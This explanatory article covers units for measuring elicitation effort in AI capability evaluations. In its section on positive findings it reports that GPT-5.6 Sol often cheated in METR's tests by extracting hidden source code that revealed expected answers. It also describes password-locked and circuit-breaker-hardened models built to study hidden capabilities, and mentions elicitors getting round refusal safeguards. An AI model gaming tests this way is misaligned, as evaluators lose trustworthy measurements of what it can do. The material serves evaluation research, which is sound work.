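# Units for measuring and reporting elicitation effort in AI evaluations

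## What elicitation effort is and why evaluators report it

Elicitation is work done after an AI model's training to get the best performance it is capable of on a task. Elicitation effort is the human time, computation, data and money used in that work. Evaluators, who may work for the developer, a government or an independent group, find out what a trained model can do by giving it tasks, and the results depend heavily on how they set up the test.

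A case from July 2026 gives an idea of how much elicitation can change a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to learn the rules by playing. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it. In one game with six levels, neither it nor any other leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first. OpenAI staff read through the model's attempts and found a fault in the testing program. The program deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the program also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the staff switched on two existing settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history instead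 of cutting it. The same model, with no further training, then solved all six levels. Its score on the benchmark's public games, which compares the number of moves a model needs with a human baseline, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote about a sixth as many tokens, which are the units of text a language model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one.

The staff repaired the scaffold (many papers call it a harness), which is the program around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and lets it act in repeated steps. Building a better scaffold, or adding a tool such as a command line or a web browser, is one family of elicitation techniques. Prompting needs the fewest resources. The elicitor (whoever does the elicitation) rewords the instructions, for instance to make the model break a problem into parts. An elicitor can also allow more inference compute, the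 computation a model uses while it works, by letting it write at greater length or by sampling several answers and keeping the best. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the kind of task in question. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before and after release. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that elicitors may also have to get round the safeguards that make a model refuse. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

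### What a failure is worth

GPT-5.6 Sol did not get beyond level one of that game in the first ARC-AGI-3 result, but it would have been wrong to conclude that it could not. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. It draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Testers observe performance, so whether a poor result reveals a lack of competence depends on what they did to bring the competence out.

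*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older and starker example. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of computer security tasks, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory bug. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% of them with one attempt at each (an attempt is one complete run of a model on one task) and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

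Bayes' rule quantifies this asymmetry. Let *p* be the evaluator's estimate, before testing, that the model has the ability, and let *d* be the chance that the elicitation would bring the ability out if it is there. After a failure, the new estimate is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 50%, a cursory try with a *d* of 20% lowers the estimate to 44%, while a thorough one with a *d* of 90% lowers it to 9%. Both teams would report that the model could not do it. After a success, the estimate is 100% whatever *d* was, so a reader does not need to know how hard the team worked.

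Nobody can measure *d* directly, so evaluators use elicitation effort as a stand-in. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) therefore says that a claim of inability is "only as good as the effort spent asking". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions is a claim about only one test configuration. For example, a model may fail a task because the limit on the run's length was too low, as AISI found in its cyber tests.

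Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has reached its best, which implies that *d* stays unknown however many hours or dollars are reported with the result. That seems right, but an effort figure does support the narrower claim that a stated amount of a stated kind of work did not bring the ability out. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could in principle be enough for misuse by people, because only abilities that people can elicit matter there. They do not extend this to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

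The narrower claim is already used in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to release. One common form relies on the system being unable to do something harmful. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks, and calls for evaluators to document the elicitation process and submit the record, with transcripts of individual runs, for independent review.

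Positive findings can also mislead, because the success may not be real. When the independent evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regarded neither number as a robust measurement. AISI's staff warn that a score can also be too high when elicitors tune their setup on the same tasks they use for the final test. A larger effort figure would not have helped in either case. Inspecting the runs addresses the first problem, and keeping some tasks back for the final test addresses the second.

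### Three distinctions

**Effort spent and improvement gained.** Score improvement is a poor measure of elicitation effort, because a score can rise a lot after little work, as it did in OpenAI's case, or stay the same after a lot of work. Claude Code and Codex are commercial programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned to their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with METR's own general-purpose scaffolds, one of which, ReAct, is little more than a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR resampled its data many times to see how stable the ranking was. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat the METR scaffold in 14.5%. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token allowance in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed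 the preliminary result. One explanation METR offers is that the companies built these products for work in which a human user keeps checking in, and its test tasks have no such user.

More spending does not reliably improve results within a single setup either. In the coding tasks of *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), repeated runs of the same problem did best at intermediate cost, and more expensive runs did no better. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) had models revise their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 and found that progress on development tasks could overstate progress on held-out tasks, which were kept unseen until the end. Eighteen of the final scaffolds were cheaper to run than before, but only five of those gained more than five points on held-out tasks.

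**Development effort** is the one-time effort of building and improving the setup, and **run effort** is the effort each attempt takes with the finished setup. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) makes the same distinction for money, between the fixed cost of optimising an agent for a task and the variable cost of running it, which depends on the number of input and output tokens. If development costs *D* in money and each attempt costs *r*, then *n* attempts cost *D* + *nr* in total, so *D*'s share of the total shrinks as *n* grows.

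One kind of effort can also replace the other. The same paper used an automatic search for worked examples to put in the prompt, spending more at the start so that each later run would cost less at the same accuracy. Similarly, in OpenAI's repair, staff spent time reading transcripts and rebuilding the scaffold, and the model then needed fewer tokens. A reader who saw only the token counts would conclude that the better result had come from less effort. A report that gives one figure therefore has to state which kind of effort it counts.

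**Planned and actual effort.** Evaluators often plan their effort beforehand. AISI has described tiers of testing that take from a few days to several weeks, and it writes its elicitation protocols before it gets access to a model, though it leaves the final prompts and settings open. A token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt, is also a plan. A model that stops early uses far less than its budget, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that token use is hard to predict because it varies so widely, even between runs of the same problem.

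The gap can even reverse. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at six settings of "reasoning effort", a control for how much a model thinks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising history.

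| Reasoning effort setting | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $49,791 | $23,457 | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | $38,166 | $21,298 | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | $48,090 | $19,285 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | $40,705 | $18,817 | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | $37,317 | $18,147 | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | $26,098 | $17,332 | 62.7% | 98.6% |

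Under the Standard scaffold, the "max" setting cost just over half as much as "none". This is probably because a model that thinks little before each move makes more moves, and each move adds the cost of processing its history again. Someone who used the setting's name as a measure of effort would have ranked the runs in almost exactly the reverse order of their cost.

### What a unit of effort should do

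A unit of elicitation effort should be something evaluators can count from records that a second person could check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers a cautious rule under which evaluators would put in more "quality-weighted elicitation effort" than an attacker would. Quality surely matters, but nobody can count effort in that unit until someone has set the weights.

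The unit should also mean the same thing to different teams. A scaffold's name does not meet this standard, because two teams could truthfully report using the same scaffold after doing very different amounts of work. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which a single scaffold scored 19.1% when the testers connected it to the benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

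Most important, more of the unit should mean a better chance of finding an ability that is there, the *d* of the formula above. Testing this requires models with abilities that the experimenters know about and have hidden. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built such models for *The Elicitation Game*. They "password-locked" some, so that the model performs well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and hardened others with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing on chosen material. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, many techniques recovered the ability of the password-locked models, and combinations of techniques still worked quite well on the hardened ones. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning and training against refusals recovered what the hardened models could do. An evaluator could have spent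 a month writing prompts for those models and learned almost nothing about whether the ability existed, and a count of hours or tokens would not show this unless the technique was reported with it.

The chance of discovery also depends on the grader. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues that an evaluator can certify only the distinctions it can draw, and that more work on the model does not make those distinctions finer. Effort figures usually describe work on the model, so they would not show whether the grader can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

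Finally, a unit should be hard to inflate without improving the search. A team that wants its negative finding to look well founded has a reason to report a large effort figure, and waste can also inflate the figure unintentionally. *What Does a Harness Buy?* mentions one model that scored 57.8% on a public benchmark under one scaffold and 52.1% under another, and the lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens. The need to avoid inflation is in some tension with the need for countability, because the quantities a computer logs automatically are often the ones that waste inflates most easily.

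### Upper limits and typical performance

Evaluators aim to elicit different levels of performance. AISI, which is concerned with dangerous abilities, wants to test models at the upper limit of what they can do. Google DeepMind aims for the performance that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says elicitation should reach whatever level suits the thing being measured, which may be performance in ordinary use rather than the upper limit. The guidance builds on a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, released for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft calls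 elicitation "performance optimisation".

ARC Prize now reports results from both of its scaffolds because they measure different things. One shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, had already acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings could create a parity problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he finds the practice acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

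What a reader needs to know about elicitation effort depends on the evaluation's aim. Someone relying on a claimed upper limit needs to know everything the team tried, including the prompts and scaffolds it discarded, because the team may have stopped searching too soon. When the aim is to measure typical performance, too much effort can also be a problem. A month spent perfecting a prompt that no ordinary user would write makes the result less typical, so a reader would want to know how closely the tested setup matches the one users have.

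## Person-hours and calendar time

A person-hour is one hour of work by one person. Two people who each spend four hours on a prompt put in eight person-hours, as does one person who spends eight hours on it. Most person-hours in elicitation are development effort. Expert red teaming, in which domain experts probe what a model can do, is an exception because each additional session takes more of the experts' time. Partly for that reason, AISI usually tests each red-teaming scenario only once.

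Software project managers have counted labour in a similar way for decades. The University of Southern California's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* describes a 1990s method for estimating the effort and time a software project will need. The method measures effort in person-months. A person-month is the time one person spends on the project in a month, excluding holidays and allowing for weekends off. The method treats the schedule, which is the calendar time the project takes, as a separate quantity. In the manual's example, a project of 50 person-months has a schedule of 11 months, so four or five people work on it on average. Person-time equals calendar time multiplied by the average number of people working, so a reader needs two of these figures to work out the third.

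### What counts as an hour of elicitation

Two teams can agree on this definition and still count very different things. One workable set of rules would be:

| Work | Count it? | Where the line is hard to draw |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and revising prompts | Yes, including discarded versions | Prompts the team wrote earlier for another model |
| Building or adapting a scaffold | Yes | General improvements that also serve other projects |
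| Reading transcripts | Yes, when looking for something to fix | Reading that also serves to grade the answers |
| Fixing bugs | Only if the bug changed what the model could see or do | Faults that affect some attempts and not others |
| Advice from domain experts | Yes, listed by role | Informal conversations that nobody logs |
| Waiting for runs | Only if someone has to watch | Waiting while doing other work |
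| Writing test tasks, collecting human baselines | No | Tasks written only to try out changes |

The total should include hours spent on discarded work. A team that reported only the hours behind its final prompt would make the search look much smaller than it was. The COCOMO manual counts discarded work similarly when estimating a project's size. If a project delivers 100,000 instructions and discards another 20,000 because the requirements changed, the manual sets its size at 120,000.

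Waiting time can distort a person-hour total more than any other item. If a set of runs takes twelve hours, an engineer who starts it in the evening and goes home spends a few minutes on it, while a colleague who starts it in the morning and watches the screen might log a full day for the same elicitation. Person-hours can also understate the value of expert advice, since two hours with a virologist could prevent a week of badly aimed prompting but would add little to the total.

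Some labour-intensive evaluation work is not elicitation. A commenter on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* wrote that several researcher-years went into measuring how long people take on the tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, two of METR's test suites. That work makes the scores easier to interpret but does not improve the model's performance. If METR added those thousands of hours to its elicitation total, they would far exceed all the other hours in it.

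Teams can keep reliable time records, at least in ordinary software work. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a study of software defects at one company, describes a time-logging practice that the company has refined for more than a decade. The developer and a manager agree on an estimated duration before each task, the developer logs the actual hours afterward, and managers routinely review the logs for consistency. An evaluation team could do the same with the categories in the table. Comparing the estimates with the logged hours would also show how far the actual effort departed from the plan, but an outsider would still have to trust the log.

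### Calendar time and access windows

"Two weeks of elicitation" could mean 20 person-hours, if one person spent two hours a day on it for ten working days, or 800 person-hours, if ten people each worked on it for 40 hours a week.

AISI's early description of its testing tiers uses "1-2 weeks" in two of them, but the phrase covers different work in each. In the light tier, it covers the whole process for automated tests, including quality assurance and reporting, and the tests themselves take only a few days. In the standard tier, it covers only the testing, which includes manual elicitation for the particular model, new attack strategies and some expert red teaming. The standard tier's 1-2 weeks probably involve far more human work, but the description doesn't give staffing for either tier.

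Calendar time also tends to shrink real differences in effort, because bigger jobs usually get bigger teams. In its simplest form, the COCOMO manual's equation for the schedule is roughly

months = 3 × (person-months)^0.33

which gives about 11 months for 50 person-months and about 22 months for 400. Eight times the work takes only twice as long. The equation describes software projects that last months or years, so its numbers do not carry over to a ten-day evaluation, but the same thing happens whenever a manager adds staff to meet a deadline.

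Calendar time also matters because elicitation is partly sequential: someone changes the setup, waits for the runs, reads the transcripts and decides what to change next. If that cycle takes two days, a team of any size can complete only five cycles in ten working days. Ten people can try more ideas in parallel, but none of them can use results from runs that haven't finished. They also have to spend time keeping each other informed, which the COCOMO manual gives as one of the main reasons why effort grows faster than project size. Ten people working for two weeks and two people working for ten weeks may both spend 800 hours, but they carry out different searches, so a report needs both person-hours and calendar time to distinguish them.

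Outside evaluators are also limited by the access window, the period in which the developer lets them use the model. Their project can take more calendar time than the window, since a team can build a scaffold on older models before the window opens and keep reading transcripts after it closes.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews how long outside evaluators get access to models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators got a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. They found no company that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days. *Frontier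 AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can use basic prompting, public benchmarks and existing tools, but usually lack the time to build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests. They assume constant staffing, so a longer window means more expert hours. This assumption is reasonable when one team plans its own work, but not when comparing teams of different sizes. For example, twelve people working full time for one week put in 480 hours, the same as three people working full time for 20 business days.

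How much evaluators can do in an hour also depends on the kind of access they have. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can partly make up for a short access period by letting evaluators see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, because they then need fewer samples for a statistically solid result. But other kinds of access take time to learn to use. During a long access period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators studied.

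The window may matter less if evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes reviews in which outsiders get deep access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Both sides agree on the terms beforehand, and the outsiders can ask for more access later. Person-hours would be harder to count in such a review, because the developer's employees would also be answering questions and fetching records. Their time counts as elicitation effort if it helps get better performance from the model, but time spent on vetting or arranging escorts does not. According to the paper, such measures can also slow a review.

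### What a few days bought with o1-preview and o1

METR evaluated two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 a few months later. These evaluations are old now, but they show the effect of a small amount of elicitation time unusually clearly. The models reasoned at length before answering, and scaffolds designed for earlier models did not suit them well.

METR had access to o1-preview for only about ten days. Its staff made a few changes to the scaffold, and performance on tasks that required the model to take many steps rose substantially. One METR researcher later described the work as only a few days of human effort, which would be perhaps 24 to 40 hours for one person, although the description doesn't specify how many people were involved. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable when the time ran out, and METR said it could not confidently put an upper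 bound on the model's capabilities.

The experience with o1 was similar. About 70% of its failures seemed to be spurious, meaning that something other than a lack of ability caused them, such as confusion about the format for using a tool. The METR researcher cautioned that the category was broad and that not all of these problems would be easy to fix. With earlier models, about half of the spurious failures had been fixable with a small amount of work. If the same was true of o1, a similar amount of work would have removed the spurious cause of about a third of all its failures. METR had also tested an earlier version of o1 than the one OpenAI released.

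In these evaluations, a few person-hours produced large gains. METR spent only a few days on o1-preview, and the model's score rose sharply and was still rising when access ended. The continued rise was the useful information, because readers might have dismissed the result as shallow if they knew only the time spent, or assumed elicitation was complete if they knew only the gain. Outsiders continued the elicitation work after the release, and scaffolds such as AIDE brought further substantial gains in o1-preview's coding.

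The o1 case also suggests that equal hours may not give each model an equal chance. If a new model behaves much like the last one, the old scaffold may work immediately, leaving the team's time for refinements. With a new kind of model, the team may spend the same hours getting it to call its tools correctly. One of the key questions AISI lists is how much effort to spend on model-specific elicitation when time is short, and how this affects comparisons between models. Giving every model 40 hours is easy to state and to check, but it probably favours models that resemble their predecessors.

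### When most of the hours go on repairs

Suppose two teams each spend 80 hours improving prompts and the scaffold. The first has a stable testing system and spends another 20 hours on repairs. The second spends another 320 hours on crashed servers and broken software. The second team can truthfully report 400 hours and the first 100, although both put the same effort into eliciting the model's abilities.

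Leaving out all repairs would also be wrong. OpenAI's staff tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3 by fixing a program that kept deleting the model's reasoning, and METR's o1 work consisted largely of finding failures that were not really the model's. A reasonable test is whether the fault changed what the model could see or do during an attempt. Deleting the reasoning did, so the hours spent fixing it count as elicitation. Hours spent recovering from a server crash that destroyed finished results don't count, because the team only had to run the same attempts again. A command-line tool that sometimes stops responding is a borderline case, since it spoils some attempts but not others. A team could log hours spent on such faults under a separate heading and let readers decide whether to count them.

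Even with such a rule, inefficient teams get credit for more effort, because a well-organised team completes the same search in fewer person-hours and a skilled elicitor may need fewer still. Person-hours are therefore more useful for comparing one team's evaluations over time, when staff and systems change little, than for ranking different teams.

### When AI agents do the elicitation

Person-hours measure effort even less well when an engineer hands the work to AI agents. Suppose one engineer spends an eight-hour day supervising 30 agents that write prompts, change the scaffold, run the tests and read the transcripts. The engineer has worked eight person-hours, and the agents have run for a total of 240 hours. But an agent-hour is a poor substitute for a person-hour, because the work done in it depends on how fast the computers generate text and how long the agent waits for tests to finish.

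The eight hours can be hard to measure as well. An engineer who looks after agents on four projects at once may glance at each of them every few minutes. If each project's records count the full day, they total 32 hours of human work instead of eight. The eight hours have to be divided among the projects, but engineers may not be able to say how they split their attention. In a study of how much AI tools speed up software developers, METR (2026) concluded that its measurements of time spent on each task were unreliable for developers who used several agents at once.

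The amount of output from an hour of supervised work can also vary widely. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The ratio of this estimate to the time the staff actually spent ranged from about 1.5 to about 13, so 80 logged hours could represent between 120 and 1,040 hours of unaided work. The METR researcher who did the analysis thinks the true gain in productivity is substantially lower and treats the ratio as a soft upper bound. The tasks were general technical work with no special focus on elicitation, though the staff work for an organisation that evaluates AI models.

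The COCOMO manual addressed a small version of this problem in the 1990s. In one project that NIST studied, software translated 80% of the old code, and the job took 35 person-months instead of the 152 the model had predicted. The manual therefore gave automatically translated code its own term in the formula, at 2,400 statements per person-month, and let that rate vary with the technology. For elicitation agents, such a rate would go out of date with each new model, so it seems better to report the two kinds of work separately, in hours for people and in tokens or money for agents.

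Once agents write the prompts and scaffolds, person-hours mostly measure supervision: choosing what the agents should try, checking what they did and deciding when to stop. The hours then reveal little about how wide the search was, because two hours of supervision might go with a more thorough search than a month of work by hand, or with 30 agents repeating the same bad idea. They do give some indication of how closely people looked at the results, particularly if the team logs the time people spent reading transcripts. If no person read any of the runs, a reader has reason to worry about cheating and about gains that hold only on the development tasks, however much work the agents did. Teams can increasingly have agents read the transcripts too, and the remaining person-hours will then depend mostly on how far each team trusts its agents.

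## The skill of the people doing the elicitation

An hour of elicitation from someone who has worked with language models for years is probably worth more than an hour from a newcomer, so a count of person-hours needs some adjustment for skill. Google DeepMind's phrase "quality-weighted elicitation effort", from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, calls for such an adjustment, but the paper does not define the weights. The simplest version would be

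effective effort = skill × hours

where an average elicitor has a skill of 1. A team with a skill of 2 would then achieve in 40 hours what an average team achieves in 80.

A time log records the hours a team spent on elicitation, but its skill has to be measured separately. The team's score is not enough, because it also depends on the model. A team that scores 40% has elicited everything if that is the model's best possible score, but only half if the model could reach 80%. Evaluators run the test because they don't know the model's best possible score, so they cannot tell from the team's score alone whether the team was unskilled or the model incapable.

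Multiplying skill by hours is also doubtful because it implies that an unskilled team can always catch up by working longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices carried out biology tasks in a physical laboratory. Participants who used language models more did not perform better, contrary to what the formula predicts. This doesn't prove that the extra use was worthless, because the heaviest users may have been the ones who were struggling.

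### What the skill consists of

A single skill figure also doesn't show that a team can be strong in one respect and weak in another. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques and in their knowledge of the subject. Technical ability can be split further into experience with language models, familiarity with the particular model and software engineering.

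*The Prompt Report* (2024) describes a case in which a prompt engineer's lack of subject knowledge led to a bad instruction. The engineer, an expert who had written a widely used guide to prompting, spent about 20 hours on a prompt for finding signs of "entrapment" in online posts. Entrapment is a feeling of having no way out, and it can precede a suicidal crisis. Because the model was flagging too many posts, the engineer told it to count only explicit statements. But clinical experts who had looked at the posts found that people could express entrapment indirectly, so the instruction worked against the project's goal.

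*ELABORATION* (2025) measures how much an adviser's subject knowledge helps a model in competitive programming. GPT-4o scored 43.9 alone, 48.0 with feedback at the level of a student programmer and 55.8 with feedback at the level of a teacher, on problems chosen to avoid overlap with its training data. Such feedback may give away part of the solution, so some of the gain probably reflects the adviser's knowledge rather than the model's ability.

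Inexperienced users can get less from a model than it would produce alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices access to several leading models. On a molecular biology test, the novices averaged 0.253, while the best model working alone, with no worked examples in its prompt, scored 0.492. On LAB-Bench, another biology test, the scores were 0.422 and 0.605. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the users were not eliciting the models' best contributions. However, the participants also lacked subject knowledge, which may have led them to reject correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211, although a few participants had found the questions online.

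Familiarity with one model may not help with another. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with models that process images and text, tried an "expert" prompt on visual pattern puzzles. The prompt raised the accuracy of InternVL 8B by 12.7 percentage points but lowered that of the smaller InternVL 2B by 20.3. An elicitor who reused the prompt because it worked on the larger model would have made the smaller one look much worse than it was.

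### How far apart elicitors are

Software engineering made a large difference in two competitions that the research group Palisade Research used to study elicitation in March 2025. Both were capture-the-flag events, in which competitors look for hidden strings of text by exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that seven AI agents entered the first event, which had a prize pool of $7,500 and gave entrants 48 hours to solve 20 challenges. Four agents solved 19 challenges, one solved 18 and two solved 14.

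CAI, one of the top agents, solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and its team had spent about 500 developer-hours on its scaffold. A participant called Imperturbable also solved 19 and reported spending 17 hours. Taken literally, the formula would make Imperturbable about 29 times as skilled as the CAI team, but other explanations are more likely. Four agents solved 19, so the challenges were probably too easy to separate the best entries. Imperturbable also built on two existing scaffolds, and the 17 hours don't include the work of the people who made them. Finally, the competition compared whole agents, which may have used different models.

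The second event, a week later, had 62 challenges. CAI solved 20, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. The agent that solved 5, which was based on Claude Code, had solved 19 of 20 the week before. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two thirds of the new challenges required an agent to interact with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do. This can't fully explain the result, because the agent could have attempted the other 20 or so challenges. Still, a skill rating based on the first event would have been the same for CAI and Palisade's best agent.

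*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) is a more controlled comparison. The researchers gave 20 people the same model, GPT-4o, and the same spreadsheet tool. Each person wrote a prompt to sort coronavirus tweets into five grades of sentiment, looked at the model's labels and revised the prompt at least four times. The participants had no correct answers to check against. At the end, each labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers scored that person's prompts against those labels. After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine people, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. The average went from 54.2% to 55.3%.

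The participants' first prompts differed in accuracy by a standard deviation of 9.9 points. With only 50 tweets per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, which accounts for roughly half the variance. Some of the remaining variance may come from differences in how consistently people labelled their tweets. The experiment is therefore better evidence that revising without feedback achieves little than that some people are much better at prompting.

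Research on programmers has a longer history. In 1968, *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, reported "striking individual differences" in how long programmers took to debug a program. The slowest of twelve programmers took 170 hours and the fastest took 6, which is the source of the famous 28:1 ratio.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reanalyzed the original data and found that the 28:1 figure mixed people who worked interactively at a terminal with people who had to wait two hours for each result. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14:1. Excluding programmers who had used assembly language instead of the recommended high-level language lowered the ratio to 9.5:1.

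Prechelt's other objection is that the ratio of slowest to fastest tends to grow with the number of people studied, because a larger group is more likely to include someone unusually slow or fast. Prechelt proposed instead dividing the median time of the slower half of each group by that of the faster half. In data from 61 experiments, this ratio was typically about 2:1. If elicitors differ to the same extent, a typical elicitor in the slower half would need 80 hours for work that takes a typical one in the faster half 40. But programmers can usually tell when a program works, whereas elicitors have no comparable way to tell when they are done. An unskilled elicitor may therefore stop too early and still report as many hours as a skilled one.

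The gap between the best and worst scores on a leaderboard can mislead in the same way as the 28:1 ratio. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists nine hand-built scaffolds that different teams ran with Claude Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The scores range from 58.0% to 81.8%, a gap of almost 24 points, but the middle half span only about 8 points, from 66.5% to 74.7%. Nobody knows how many hours each team spent, and teams with poor results have little reason to submit them, so the full spread could be wider. Claude Code had the lowest score, which fits METR's finding that a commercial scaffold may do no better than a simple one.

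### Comparing people with automatic optimisers

An automatic prompt optimiser tries many versions of a prompt, scores them on tasks with known answers and uses the results to produce new versions. In the entrapment case, the engineer's best prompt reached an F1 score of 0.53 on the development posts. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were true cases with the share of true cases that the model found. The optimiser DSPy then ran for 16 iterations, and its best prompt scored 0.548 on the test posts, much higher than the engineer's prompts scored on those posts. But *The Prompt Report* found that combining the optimiser with human revision worked best.

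More recent results also favour optimisers when there are enough labelled examples. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) used one to improve the prompts of automated graders. On one grading task, accuracy rose from 58.07% with a hand-written prompt to 73.01% with the optimised one. Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness has an AI agent rewrite the whole scaffold after reading the code, scores and transcripts of earlier versions. With Opus 4.6, it scored 76.4% on TerminalBench-2, above eight of the nine hand-built scaffolds. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final test, which may have inflated the score, although public entrants also tune their scaffolds on this benchmark.

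When He and colleagues tried DSPy on the tweet task, it performed poorly because the participants had produced so few checked labels. An evaluator with a dozen tasks that only an expert can grade may have a similar problem.

Optimisers also differ in quality, so results still vary when one replaces the human elicitor. Lee and colleagues compared several optimisers on text classification, giving each the same AI model to propose changes and the same evaluation budget. The table shows the accuracy of each method's scaffolds on the examples used during the search.

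| Method | Best accuracy | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| TTT-Discover | 45.6% | 34.1% |
| Independent tries, with no learning between them | 44.2% | 34.0% |
| OpenEvolve | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| GEPA | 40.2% | 32.6% |

Lee and colleagues designed the winning method, so an outside comparison might find a smaller gap. Even so, readers cannot tell much about the quality of elicitation from a statement that a team "used automatic optimisation", since GEPA's best result was below that of independent tries with no learning.

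An optimiser's work is easier to reproduce than an engineer's intuition, because a second team can run the same version with the same settings and budget. An evaluator could also run a standard optimiser alongside the human team and report how far the team beat it. People still choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the starting prompt. In late 2025, *Measuring Agents in Production* found that people also wrote the prompts by hand, sometimes with a model's help, for 79% of the deployed AI agents it surveyed, while 9% had prompts from an optimiser. Evaluators may work differently from teams that build products.

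### Accounting for skill in a report

The easiest way to account for skill is to state the team's qualifications, ideally for each component separately: who knew the subject, who had worked with this model before and who built the scaffold. Computer security ratings already grade the expertise an attack needs. Stating qualifications can reveal gaps, such as a team testing virology knowledge without a virologist, but it is much weaker evidence that the work was good. Participants in a study by He and colleagues rated their own proficiency with language models at 3.85 out of 5 on average, yet half of them made their prompts worse. *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests other indirect evidence, such as following outside elicitation guidelines and passing audits of internal quality management. These show that a team has a sound process, but a team with little talent for elicitation could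 have one too.

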